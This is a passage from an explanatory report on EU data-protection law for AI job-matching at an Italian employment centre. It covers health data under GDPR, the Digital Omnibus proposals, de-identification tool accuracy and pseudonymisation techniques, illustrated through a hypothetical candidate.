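A general recruiter can go further than the centre, because most of its candidates are not on any disability register. It can ask about access needs only after shortlisting and store the answers separately from its training table. That table may then contain only ordinary personal data. The centre cannot do the same, since every row in its table describes someone registered because of a disability.

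The Court has not said how probable an inference about someone's health must be for the underlying data to count as health data. Anna's 14 months out of work could reflect illness, a weak job market or care for a parent. A gap in a CV should not count as health data just because some gaps have medical causes. A model that uses the gap to predict sick leave is different, because its output is a claim about her health. The unclear threshold worries companies that hold large amounts of ordinary data. An early draft of the Digital Omnibus, leaked in November 2025, would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, but the Commission dropped this limit before publishing its proposal.

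### Reusing records for another purpose

To decide whether a new purpose for a lawfully held record is compatible with the original one, a controller has to consider the factors in Article 6(4): the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation. If the person originally consented, the controller generally needs fresh consent or a law that permits the reuse.

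The centre collected Anna Conti's file to find her a job. Training a model to rank employers for the centre's own candidates is closely linked to that purpose and, if the data are coded, probably compatible with it, though the presence of health data weighs against compatibility. If a vendor uses the same file to improve a product for private recruiters, the link is weak and Anna would hardly expect that use.

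Article 5(1)(b) treats further processing for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, provided the safeguards in Article 89(1) are in place. In spring 2026 the EDPB issued draft Guidelines 1/2026 on research, open for comment until 25 June. According to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*, controllers would not have to carry out the compatibility test for research, but would have to check that the legal basis for the original processing also suits the new processing. An institute that receives Anna's health data still needs an Article 9 exception, because the presumption of compatibility does not supply one.

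The EDPB also accepts broad consent, which covers an area of research whose exact projects are not yet known, with appropriate safeguards. Researchers can combine it with dynamic consent, asking participants again as each project is defined. An institute could use this with the centre's candidates, preferably contacting them through someone with no influence over their placements.

Much then depends on what counts as research, because a company could describe almost any model training that way. The draft guidelines set out six indicative factors. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed a definition that, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, is deliberately broad and confirms that research may pursue commercial aims. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomes its removal by member states. In its text of February 2026, the Council of the EU instead proposed a recital under which research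 is judged by its objective characteristics and a controller's own declaration is not enough. This is a sensible rule, and a vendor tuning its ranking product would have trouble meeting it without a research question, a method and results that others could check.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, set up by Regulation 2025/327, is a separate EU route for reusing patient data. It requires holders such as hospitals to make certain electronic health data available for approved purposes, including scientific research in the health and care sectors. The regulation expressly covers training and testing algorithms, including AI systems.

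A researcher applies to a health data access body, which each member state must set up, and describes the purpose and the data needed. If the body approves, it issues a data permit. By default the researcher receives anonymised data, and gets pseudonymised data only after showing that anonymised data would not be enough. The researcher analyses the data in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which users can download only non-personal results. Article 61(3) forbids the researcher to re-identify anyone. Patients can opt out of the reuse of their data.

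An applicant with the permit must still satisfy both Article 6 and Article 9 of the GDPR. The regulation provides the basis in EU law that the Article 9 exceptions need, but the applicant must have its own legal basis under Article 6, such as a public task or legitimate interests.

If the clinic that treats Anna Conti's multiple sclerosis holds ten years of her scans and prescriptions, a university could apply to train a relapse model on those records and thousands of others. A recruiter could not use them to estimate how much sick leave applicants will take, because the regulation prohibits users from basing decisions about job offers on the data. The centre's own files will probably stay outside the scheme, since an employment service is not normally a health or care provider.

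The ban on re-identification may also affect whether the data are personal for the researcher, since a legal prohibition usually counts against identifiability. The Commission's draft recital to the Digital Omnibus, reproduced by the Council of the EU, cites this ban as an example. Relying on this argument would be premature, particularly with detailed medical histories.

The regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025 and generally applies from 26 March 2027, but the main rules on reuse start on 26 March 2029. They extend to genetic data, clinical trial data and some other categories on 26 March 2031. Until these rules apply, researchers have to use the existing exceptions and national procedures.

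### The proposed exception for AI development

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would change both conditions for AI developers. A new Article 88c would provide that developing and operating an AI system can be a legitimate interest under Article 6. A new Article 9(2)(k) would add an exception under Article 9, with conditions in a new Article 9(5).

The exception is needed because no filter will catch all the health data in a very large collection. For example, a firm might collect a million CVs to train a general matching model. Italian candidates often write that they belong to the *categorie protette*, the protected categories under Law 68, because employers with a quota to fill are looking for them. The firm filters out the phrase but misses Anna Conti's CV because she spelled it differently. It now holds health data it never wanted, and under the *Meta* judgment one such item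 may bring the whole collection under the prohibition.

Under the proposal, as the Council of the EU sets it out, the firm would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If it later found any in its training data or model, it would have to remove them. If removal required disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, the firm would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

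The accompanying recital excludes cases where the sensitive data are necessary for the purpose, so the exception would not help the centre, which deliberately includes the 67% and the work limits in its table. A legitimate interest in AI would not help either, because the centre is a public authority carrying out its task. Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that a separate provision of the AI Act lets developers use sensitive data to detect bias where strictly necessary.

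In comments published by the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that limiting the exception to a single technology undermines the GDPR's technological neutrality and could fragment the law. The exception would not cover a hospital that finds stray health data in an ordinary database. In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS asked for the exception's scope to be clearer.

The "disproportionate effort" limit seems the weakest part. The larger and messier a firm's collection, the more easily it can argue that cleaning would take too much effort, so the rule may favour firms that collected data carelessly. A firm can also put off looking for sensitive data, because it must remove them only once it identifies some. The requirement to take preventive measures reduces this risk if regulators enforce it strictly.

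Barczentewicz recommended adopting both the exception and Article 88c. White reports that Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, thinks the Commission's original proposals for AI training create more problems than simplification.

Member states explicitly opposed Article 88c in their compromise text of 15 April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but by October they had brought it back as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the position that the Council agreed on 21 October. Under this position, developers could rely on legitimate interests for AI, and health data could be present in training data only incidentally and as a residue. The duties to delete the data or, where that is technically impossible, to block them from outputs and third parties remain.

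The privacy organisation noyb objects most strongly to Article 88bis. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the text would presume an overriding legitimate interest whenever a company uses AI, and that the safeguards it mentions would apply even without it. Cornelißen thinks the company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, because that balancing is part of Article 6(1)(f). This reading fits the reference to Article 6 better, but noyb has a point about safeguards. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, whereas the Council refers to the existing right in Article 21, which generally requires people to give reasons relating to their own situation.

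The Council's rule on pseudonymised data, a new Article 25a according to Cornelißen, would also exempt recipients from both conditions if they cannot identify anyone. Processors would always remain under the GDPR, so the vendor hosting the centre's system would not benefit, though a research institute might.

None of this was law in December 2026. In early October, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in the European Parliament were still far apart. The *Data Privacy Ranking*, from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS, counts more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament. For now, a firm that finds information about Anna Conti's disability in its training data must either rely on one of the ten existing exceptions or remove it.

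## Screening fields and free text before features are computed

Even when there is a legal ground for using health data, Article 5(1)(c) GDPR requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose (data minimisation). Somebody at the centre therefore writes down what each field in Anna Conti's file is for, and any field without a stated use is not passed to the data team. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for firms that gather training data from websites, recommend a similar routine, in which the firm defines precise collection criteria, takes an inventory of the data and filters out unwanted categories before collecting anything. This is easier for the centre because it designed its own forms.

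Nobody knows which fields improve a model until someone has tried them, so the centre can make the trial itself the stated use. The team can then compare rankings with and without a field on a limited sample, and drop the field if the rankings are no better. Data minimisation also requires the data to be adequate, so the centre cannot drop Anna's limits on work when it drops her diagnosis.

### The field inventory

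An inventory adds a stated use and a reason to the screening decisions for Anna Conti's file:

| Field | Stated use | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | None in matching | Drop | Staff who contact her can open the original file |
| Phone number | None in matching | Drop | It tells the model nothing about jobs |
| Tax code | Joining records about one person | Replace with a code | A random code joins records without revealing her birth date |
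| Home address | Travel to work | Coarsen to municipality | The street comes close to identifying her |
| 14 March 1987 | Comparing results across ages | Coarsen to 1987 | No use needs the day or month |
| Disability of 67% | Checking the 45% threshold | Keep | Hiring subsidies use other thresholds |
| Bookkeeping skills | Matching her to vacancies | Keep | The model cannot rank jobs without them |
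| 14 months out of work | Predicting whether a placement lasts | Keep | The team has not yet chosen the bands |
| Case note | Finding limits on work | Keep only the limits | The limits make the diagnosis unnecessary |

Of the fields the table marks "keep", the 67% has the weakest justification. If the centre never uses the subsidy thresholds, it only needs to know whether Anna is above 45%, so staff could send the data team a "yes" instead of the number.

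Khan, Menten and Peeters (2025), in *An Algorithmic Pipeline for GDPR-Compliant Healthcare Data Anonymisation*, automated part of this sorting for health tables. Their program scores each column by how distinctive its values are. In a mock table of 500 rows, it labelled columns scoring above 25% as sensitive, those from 1% to 25% as quasi-identifiers, and the rest as neither. This can help staff find quasi-identifiers they have overlooked. But a yes/no column for multiple sclerosis has only two values, so it would probably score near zero and be labelled as neither. Somebody at the centre also still has to decide whether matching needs the column, because the score doesn't measure that.

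### Why a list of permitted fields is safer

A block-list removes the fields it names and lets the rest through, while an allow-list lets through only the fields it names. Both lists can produce the same table when the centre first writes them.

Block-lists and allow-lists give different results when the fields change. Suppose a software update adds an "emergency contact" field to every file. With a block-list, the names and phone numbers of 2,000 relatives end up in the data team's copy, and nobody notices because nothing breaks. An allow-list leaves the new field out. It can fail too, for example if the update renames "skills" and the column arrives empty, but then the rankings get worse and somebody complains.

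Some recruitment datasets already work this way. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PJB*, built a job-matching benchmark from nearly 200,000 real CVs, removing names and contact details on intake and keeping only the competency and experience fields the evaluation needed. The CVs in *JobResQA* (2026), a reading-comprehension benchmark, keep only job titles and skills, and placeholders replace the other details its software extracts.

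A list of permitted fields does not control what staff type into them. For example, someone may enter "bookkeeping, ring her husband after five" under skills. The centre also needs to restrict the values, with skills chosen from a fixed catalogue, months entered as whole numbers and municipalities taken from the official list. An entry that doesn't fit should go to a member of staff, not to the data team.

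### Finding identifiers in a case note

A case note can hold names, phone numbers, diagnoses and limits on work in one paragraph, so the centre cannot simply keep or drop the whole note. De-identification tools find and remove identifiers in such text. Many follow the US health privacy law HIPAA, which lists 18 categories of identifier, and try to leave the clinical content intact. Such a tool would delete Anna Conti's name from her note but leave "sclerosi multipla". The centre wants both removed, so a tool of this kind would not be enough even if it made no mistakes.

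The oldest method is to search for patterns. An Italian tax code has sixteen letters and digits in a fixed arrangement, and the last is a check letter calculated from the other fifteen. A string with the right arrangement and check letter is almost certainly a tax code. But if a clerk mistypes one character, the check usually fails, although the code still identifies Anna. The software should therefore remove anything that looks like a tax code, even if the check letter is wrong. Patterns also work well for e-mail addresses and most dates, but they can't find surnames.

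The centre can also search each note for details it already holds about that candidate, such as her name, phone number and street. This takes little effort and catches a lot, but it misses nicknames, misspellings and mentions of relatives.

Trained entity recognisers find names from their context. People mark every identifier in a set of training notes, and the recogniser learns to label each word in a new note as a name, a place, a date or not an identifier. Many were trained on the i2b2 collection, American hospital notes released for a 2014 competition. They can catch a surname that appears on no list, but they do worse on writing unlike their training notes.

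A large language model can work from written instructions, without any marked-up notes, and staff can add local terms to the instructions. Letting the model rewrite the whole note is risky, because it may change more than the identifiers. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025) found that one small model, Gemma-7b-IT, invented medical histories and treatment advice. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) avoids this by asking the model only for a list of identifiers. Ordinary software then finds each item in the original note and removes it, ignoring anything on the list that the note does not contain. Having the model check its own list did not help, because it then rejected about a quarter of the genuine identifiers.

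Burkin's toolkit combines patterns, a recogniser and a language model, and removes whatever any of them finds. If one of them crashes, the toolkit returns nothing. Without this safeguard, a pipeline could pass on raw notes, because a crashed detector produces the same empty list of findings as a clean note.

### Sending notes to an outside model

*ASQ-PHI* (Weatherhead, Golovko and McCaffrey, 2026) describes a "safe handoff" point, where text must lose its identifiers before it goes to an outside service. A centre that uses a hosted language model to remove the identifiers misses this point, because the provider receives the notes with the identifiers still in them. The provider is then a processor, and before signing an agreement the centre has to know where the provider stores the notes, for how long, and whether it trains on them.

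Some projects remove identifying details from text before sharing it. For *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (2025), researchers removed names, addresses, pictures and contact details from donated CVs by hand before an outside service parsed them. For the Chinese study *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, researchers sent de-identified patient narratives to an external model with their ethics board's approval but without a formal data processing agreement. Sending them without an agreement would breach the GDPR if any of the narratives still counted as personal data.

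The centre may not need an outside model. Burkin ran everything on one workstation with a 16 GB graphics card, and the language model took about 0.4 seconds per nursing note. At that speed, 2,000 case notes would take about 13 minutes.

### How accurate the tools are

Recall and precision measure a tool's accuracy. Recall is the share of identifiers in the text that the tool finds, and precision is the share of its removals that were identifiers.

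Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, tested tools on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas, with 5,322 marked identifiers. Burkin used American nursing notes with 889 identifiers and discharge summaries with 29,023. Both sets had realistic substitutes in place of the original details. Kuo and colleagues used 3,650 radiology and pathology records from Oxford hospitals.

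| Method | Test text | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | Cancer notes (Palacios and colleagues) | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| Patterns alone | Nursing notes (Burkin) | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Trained recogniser (OpenMed) | Cancer notes | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| Trained recogniser (Stanford/Penn) | Nursing notes | 96.1% | 63.6% |
| Trained recogniser (Stanford/Penn) | Discharge summaries | 73.8% | 98.3% |
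| Language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Cancer notes | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| Local language model and patterns | Nursing notes | 96.5% | 83.2% |
| Local language model, patterns and recogniser | Nursing notes | 98.9% | 54.3% |
| Microsoft's de-identification service | Oxford records (Kuo and colleagues) | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| One clinician | Oxford records | 98.6% | 96.7% |

The figures are comparable only within each test. Burkin counts an identifier as found if the tool detects any part of it, while Palacios and colleagues require the whole identifier to be removed. Burkin's patterns-only result also comes from the half of the nursing notes used for development. Still, in both American tests, patterns alone miss far too much, and language models do about as well as the best recognisers or better.

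High recall on one kind of text does not carry over to another. The Stanford/Penn recogniser's recall dropped from 96.1% to 73.8% on the discharge summaries, mostly because it found only 41% of the names that Burkin had inserted where the original placeholder did not indicate its type. That may exaggerate the problem, since real names often come with more context. But Burkin also cites an earlier test in which a model trained on the i2b2 notes found 39% of the names in the nursing notes, while tools that use dictionaries found 97%. Language models' performance also varies with the type of text. In Oxford, GPT-4's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.949 on general pathology reports and 0.672 on X-ray reports about bones and joints.

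Tuning a tool to local text helps it find some identifiers but can make it miss others. In the Oxford test, AnonCAT at first found only 23.6% of phone numbers because it did not recognise the hospital's internal extensions. After training on local examples, it found 98.7%, but its recall for names fell from 98.1% to 78.5%. Palacios and colleagues instead added four kinds of local identifier, such as hospital abbreviations and building names, to their model's instructions. The model then found 48 of the 61 identifiers it had missed.

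The human annotations used to score the tools are also incomplete. In Texas, the language models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these and confirmed that all were real identifiers. After annotators corrected the ten notes with the most disagreement, the model's recall on those notes with basic instructions fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. These were the worst cases, so the drop across all 100 notes would be smaller, but published recall figures are probably somewhat too high.

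None of these results comes from employment notes in Italian. *ClinFly*, a tool for medical reports in languages other than English, found 443 of 449 identifiers in 50 reports. The evidence for smaller languages is thinner. *Morpheus* (2026), a local tool for Greek, was tested on 500 notes written by a language model.

CVs are closer to the centre's own files. Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, checked a Dutch tool that suggests the order in which a hiring committee should read applications. The tool removes identifiers before scoring and sends nothing to third parties. On 300 synthetic CVs it removed every e-mail address, 96.6% of surnames and 87.9% of phone numbers. Patterns can miss phone numbers because people write them in many ways.

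### What 98% recall leaves behind

Suppose each of the 2,000 candidates has one case note with six identifiers, such as the candidate's name, phone number and tax code, a relative's name, a doctor's name and a date. A tool with 98% recall misses 240 of these 12,000 identifiers. If the misses are independent, the probability that the tool removes all six identifiers from a note is 0.98⁶, or about 0.886. The other 11.4% of notes, about 228 or roughly one in nine, still contain at least one identifier.

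Misses are not independent, because tools fail repeatedly for the same reasons. In the Dutch CV tool, name detection failed completely on names with a middle initial. Fixing this raised the removal of surnames from 92.3% to 96.6%. All three of ClinFly's serious misses were mothers' maiden names.

De-identification models can miss more identifiers for some groups of people than for others. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained models on American discharge summaries, then tested them on English notes in which they had replaced the names, addresses and phone numbers with ones typical of other languages. Recall for BERT, a widely used type of model, fell from 99% to 80% with Mandarin identifiers, 77% with Spanish and 75% with Bengali. When they trained such models on identifiers from a mixture of languages, recall was 95% or higher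 even for a language they had left out.

An average can hide this entirely. Suppose the tool has 80% recall on the notes of 200 of the centre's candidates, whose names and addresses it handles badly, and finds everything in the other 1,800 notes. Overall recall is still 98%, and the tool still misses 240 identifiers, but all of them belong to those 200 people. About 148 of the 200, nearly three-quarters, have a note with at least one identifier left in it, although fewer notes are affected overall than in the independent case.

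Adding a second tool helps less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests, because the tools miss some of the same identifiers. In Burkin's development tests, the language model missed 4.4% of identifiers and the recogniser missed 13%. If their misses were independent, the two together would have missed only 0.6%. They actually missed 1.3%, which is still much better than either alone. Tools of the same kind overlap more. In the Texas test, the four best language models had a fifth of their misses in common, mostly partial dates and local names.

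### Details that identify without being identifiers

A note may record that a candidate was the last bell-founder in the valley, or lost two fingers when the roof of the village sports hall fell in. A tool that removes only names, numbers and dates would leave both details in. Many people in the valley would know who the candidate was, which can be enough to make the person identifiable under the EDPB's test.

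News reports of local accidents can also identify patients. Palacios and colleagues cite a study that used news reports alone to match 35 of 81 named patients to their Washington State hospital records, which contained no names or addresses.

A language model could flag unusual details, but it would have to know that the valley had only one bell-founder. The centre would do better to withhold the text and pass on a completed form instead. *eCREAM-MedCorpus* (Labruna, Bertolini and colleagues, 2026) uses such a form for emergency-department notes. The form has 132 fixed items. Most are yes/no questions, and the rest take a number or a choice from a short list. An item stays "unknown" unless the note supports a value.

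A case manager, or a model running inside the centre, could fill in a similar form from Anna Conti's note, with items such as "can stand for more than an hour: no". "Bell-founder" becomes "metalworking" from the skills catalogue, and the mention of the sports hall stays in the centre because no item covers it. The form acts as an allow-list for free text, so it will lose useful facts that nobody foresaw. Staff or software will also sometimes tick the wrong box, but these errors affect the quality of the matching and do not reveal a name. Unusual combinations of answers can still single somebody out, so the finished feature table needs its own test.

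The Italian project's hospitals also remove names, dates and diagnoses before the notes leave the site, and then run certified software to catch details of relatives. Even with a form and these steps, four of the 18 Italian ethics committees the project approached raised objections that it could not resolve.

### Removing too much

Anna Conti is a bookkeeper whose surname is also the Italian word for "accounts". Software that deletes her surname wherever it appears will also remove "conti" from phrases like "tenuta dei conti" (keeping the accounts), damaging the evidence of her main skill.

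Removing too much text can make notes useless. In the Oxford test, a small version of Llama 3 found 99% of the identifying words, but only 7.7% of the words it removed were identifying, and the rest included diagnoses and symptoms. Low precision is not always this damaging, because identifiers make up a small part of most notes. Burkin's most cautious combination had a precision of 54% but removed only 0.57% of the text that should have stayed.

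The harm from de-identification depends on which words the tool removes. It may mistake the name in "Parkinson's disease" or the number in "no lifting above 10 kg" for identifying information. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a survey of language models for de-identification, warns that wrong removals may change clinically relevant facts and that the field lacks a standard way to measure the loss. If the tool deletes the lifting limit and the next step treats the gap as "no limit", the model will recommend warehouse jobs to somebody who cannot do them. The tool should therefore leave a visible placeholder, and the feature should be set to "unknown".

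### Checking a sample by hand

People have to read a random sample of the output to estimate how many notes still contain identifiers. If reviewers at the centre read 200 of the 2,000 cleaned notes and find no identifier, the leak rate is below 1.5% with 95% confidence, by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size). Up to 30 notes could still contain an identifier.

Correcting the identifiers found in a sample does not remove those in the unread records. In the Chinese psychiatric study, reviewers read 500 narratives, about 5% of the total, and found and fixed seven potential indirect identifiers. At the same rate, the unread 95% would contain about 130 more.

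Reviewers also miss things. In Oxford, a single clinician found 98.6% of the identifying words, and every disagreement between two clinicians arose because one had missed a word, so two readers per note are better than one. At least one of them needs to see the original alongside the cleaned version, since nobody can spot a wrongly deleted work limit from the cleaned note alone. That reader should be one of the few people at the centre who are already allowed to see the full file.

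A random sample of 200 would contain only about 20 notes from the group of 200 candidates whose names the tool handles badly. The centre should read extra notes from such groups, and from any office that has its own abbreviations. When a reviewer finds a missed name, the centre should work out why the tool missed it and search all 2,000 notes for other names missed for the same reason before releasing any.

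## Replacing identifiers with pseudonyms

Screening leaves one direct identifier in Anna Conti's record, her tax code. The centre needs an identifier to link her skills, her limits on work and the outcomes of any past placements, so it replaces the tax code with a pseudonym such as 48213 instead of deleting it. How well this protects her depends on how the centre produces the pseudonym, who can reverse it and how many tables share it.

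### What the EDPB expects

In Guidelines 01/2025, the EDPB turns the legal definition of pseudonymisation into three tasks for the controller: transform the data, keep the additional information separate, and prevent attribution within the pseudonymisation domain. Preventing attribution means protecting the pseudonymisation secret and controlling where the coded data go. Random codes do not pseudonymise the data if the data team can open the original files, because the EDPB counts those files as additional information.

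The legal definition covers the whole record, so the centre also has to deal with quasi-identifiers. How much it must change depends on the domain. If a few analysts work on a closed system with no internet access, the centre may be able to keep Anna's municipality and birth year. If it also wants protection against thieves or a curious maintenance contractor, it has to consider everything those people could look up. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital copies treatment data into a less secure database so that administrators can study its billing. It encrypts the patient and case numbers, leaves out discharge letters, and excludes notorious cases entirely. The centre might likewise have to exclude its bell-founder.

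The guidelines are still a draft. Comments were due by 14 March 2025, and in November 2026 the EDPB's consultation page mentioned no final version. CIPL (2025), a data policy think tank, had urged the EDPB to wait for the SRB judgment, and the EDPB has in effect done so. In a discussion paper for a December 2025 stakeholder event, it wrote that it was reassessing its work in light of the ruling. The Greek insurers' association, which attached the paper to its circular *Εκδήλωση του EDPB για την ανωνυμοποίηση και την ψευδωνυμοποίηση* (2025), expected the final text during 2026.

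### Lookup tables

With a lookup table, the software draws a random number for each new tax code, checks that the number isn't already in use, and adds a row containing the tax code and the number. When the same tax code comes up again, the software finds the row and reuses the number. The check for duplicates matters when the numbers are short. If the centre drew 2,000 five-digit numbers without it, about 20 pairs of candidates would share a number (2,000 × 1,999 / 2, divided by 100,000), and the feature table would merge their records.

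The number 48213 contains no information about Anna Conti, so nobody can work back to her from the code alone, however fast computers become. The EDPB considers this an advantage when the protection has to last a long time. The numbers must be unpredictable, though. Workshop slides by Gruschka, of the University of Oslo, show one table of random numbers and another of sequential numbers. Sequential numbers would reveal the order in which people registered, so a friend who registered right after Anna could find her code by subtracting one from their own.

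The drawback is that the table is itself personal data. It has a row for every candidate, so anyone who steals it along with the coded records can immediately name all 2,000 people.

### Why a plain hash fails

Developers often prefer to calculate the pseudonym from the identifier so that they don't have to maintain a lookup table. They commonly use a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a fixed-length string. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to run the function backwards.

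An attacker can recover an identifier from its hash by hashing every possible value and looking for a match. Suppose the centre used the hash of Anna's phone number as her code. A ten-digit number has 10¹⁰ possible values. At 10⁹ hashes a second, which a good graphics card exceeds, trying them all takes ten seconds. Italian mobile numbers begin with 3, which cuts the time to about one second. The attacker can compare each hash with the whole column of codes, so the same search exposes every candidate's number.

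Guessing a tax code blindly would take two and a half years at the same speed, because there are some 8 × 10¹⁶ combinations of six letters for the name, two sexes, 45 years of birth dates and about 8,000 municipalities. But the code follows from a person's name, sex, birth date and place of birth, so a former colleague who knows these facts about Anna can compute her tax code, hash it once and find her row. If the colleague doesn't know where she was born, trying every municipality takes eight millionths of a second. The computed code is wrong only if someone else would have had the same one and the tax authority gave Anna a substitute, with letters in place of some digits, and there are at most 127 substitutes to try.

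ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers brute force, dictionary search and guesswork as the main attacks on pseudonyms in *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* (2019). A defence against one does not always work against another. The EDPB advises developers who use hash functions to choose ones designed for passwords, such as argon2, which are deliberately slow. If each hash takes a tenth of a second, hashing every ten-digit phone number takes about 32 years on one processor. A former colleague who already knows a person's number needs only one hash to check it, so the delay offers little protection.

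Adding a fixed string, called a salt, to the input before hashing helps only if the attacker can neither see nor guess it. The German Medizininformatik-Initiative, a medical research network, hashes record numbers together with a second pseudonym for each patient. According to its documentation, the number of possible strings, which is Aⁿ for n characters from an alphabet of size A, must be large enough to withstand brute force. A five-digit salt has 10⁵ possible values, which take a ten-thousandth of a second to try. The EDPB gives the date of the transformation as an example of a poor secret, since ten years contain only about 3,650 dates. Its example of a good secret is a random string of 20 letters and digits, which has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values if it uses both upper and lower case.

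### Keyed hashes and encryption

A keyed hash makes the secret part of the calculation. The usual form is HMAC, a type of message authentication code:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K′ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K′ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here m is the tax code, K the secret key and H a hash function such as SHA-256. K′ is the key padded with zeros to H's block length (64 bytes for SHA-256), ⊕ is the bitwise exclusive-or, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and ipad and opad are fixed, public strings. The software hashes the key together with the tax code, then hashes the key together with the result. The second hash prevents an attacker who has seen one output from extending it into a valid output for a longer message.

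The centre stores one short key instead of a list of people. The former colleague can still compute Anna's tax code but needs the key to turn it into her pseudonym. If the colleague has the key, the function gives no more protection than a plain hash. A custodian can also rebuild the lookup table in a fraction of a second by running the centre's 2,000 tax codes through the function. The EDPB generally prefers one-way functions to encryption because they are hard to reverse even for someone with the key. For tax codes that advantage is small, because anyone who knows a few facts about a person can compute that person's tax code. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company applies a keyed function only to values that are hard enough to guess, and removes the others.

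HMAC pseudonyms are also long, at 64 hexadecimal digits with SHA-256. If the centre shortened them to five decimal digits, about 20 pairs of candidates would again share a code, this time with no table to prevent it.

Deterministic encryption uses a key to scramble the tax code the same way every time, and the same key unscrambles it. An Italian tax code is 16 characters long, exactly one block for AES, the standard encryption algorithm, so the centre can encrypt it in a single step. Longer values, such as e-mail addresses, need a method designed for repeated use of the same key, because simply encrypting them block by block shows where two addresses have a block in common. The EDPB recommends encryption whose output reveals nothing about the input. A deterministic method cannot quite achieve this, since it always reveals when two rows have the same tax code, which the data team needs to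 know to join its tables.

| Method | What the centre stores | Who can get from code to person | What a thief with the secret and the coded records learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | One row per candidate | Anyone with the table | The tax codes of all 2,000 candidates |
| Plain hash | Nothing | Anyone who can compute or guess the identifier | There is no secret to steal |
| HMAC | One key | Anyone with the key who can compute or guess the identifier | Who is behind each code whose tax code the thief can compute |
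| Deterministic encryption | One key | Anyone with the key | Every tax code in the data, without guessing |

For 2,000 people the lookup table is probably the best choice. It is small, it allows short codes, and the custodians can replace one person's code without changing anyone else's. HMAC makes more sense for a hospital group with millions of records, or where several sites have to produce the same pseudonym without consulting a common table. Encryption is convenient when staff must reverse codes constantly, but the centre then depends entirely on one key.

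### One code for everything, or several

The EDPB distinguishes pseudonyms by how much of a person's data they link. A person pseudonym stays the same in all the data a controller holds about someone. A relationship pseudonym stays the same within one kind of dealing, such as looking for a job, and a transaction pseudonym changes with each event.

If the centre uses 48213 for Anna everywhere, the data team and anyone else who obtains the tables can join her skills, limits, visits and placements in any combination. Suppose about 40 of the 2,000 candidates visit the centre on a given day, and a neighbour has seen Anna go in on three dates. If the tables leak, the neighbour will find about 40 codes under the first date. If visits were random, we would expect only about 0.8 other candidates to have come on both the first and second dates (1,999 × 0.02²), and 0.016 on all three. The one code that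 appears on all three dates is therefore almost certainly Anna's, and it leads to her skills, her 67% and her limits on work. With a new code for each visit, the neighbour would find three lists of about 40 codes, with no code in common.

With relationship pseudonyms, Anna might be 48213 as a job seeker and 90377 as a participant in one of the centre's training courses. The team can build the matching table, but it can't add her course attendance without going through the custodians. The centre needs a separate lookup table for each relationship, or a separate key if it uses HMAC. It can also use different pseudonyms for each recipient. If a software vendor and a research institute both receive 48213, they can combine their records on her, so the EDPB asks controllers to consider replacing pseudonyms before sending data out.

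The EDPB prefers transaction pseudonyms where the purpose allows them. A matching model cannot work from them alone, because each row of its feature table combines facts from several sources. The custodians can solve this by joining the tables themselves and giving the data team the joined rows with new codes. The team can then train a model but cannot connect this year's extract with last year's. It also has to ask the custodians whenever it suspects an error in a join. In a small organisation, this may happen often enough to tempt somebody to hand over the table.

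An institute that receives a single extract and returns nothing about individuals may not need pseudonyms. The EDPB recommends leaving them out unless the recipient has to match records that arrive at different times or send back information about individuals.

### Who holds the secret

Somebody outside the data team has to keep the table or key. In an example from the EDPB, an agency that pays subsidies to businesses sets up a separate verification unit. The unit replaces the identities of the businesses' employees with random codes, new ones for each application. When the agency wants to check an employee's qualifications, it gives the unit that employee's code, and the unit asks the business for documents.

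In another of the EDPB's examples, a dental implant register uses an outside trust centre. The dentist sends the treatment data to the register and the patient's identity to the trust centre, both under the same temporary code. The trust centre finds or creates the patient's permanent pseudonym and sends it to the register with the temporary code. The register attaches the pseudonym to the treatment data, and everyone deletes the temporary code. This keeps the patient's identity from the register and the treatment data from the trust centre.

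An employment centre with few staff may have its custodians and its data team in the same office, so technical limits matter more there. The EDPB suggests hardware security modules, which use a key without revealing it, along with logs and limits on the number of requests. Without a limit, a curious employee could convert all 2,000 tax codes and keep the results without ever seeing the key. With a limit of 50 manual requests a day, that would take 40 days and leave a long record in the log.

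Two custodians can also split a key K so that neither can use it alone. One of them keeps a random string R of the same length, and the other keeps K ⊕ R. Each part looks random on its own, but combining them gives R ⊕ (K ⊕ R) = K.

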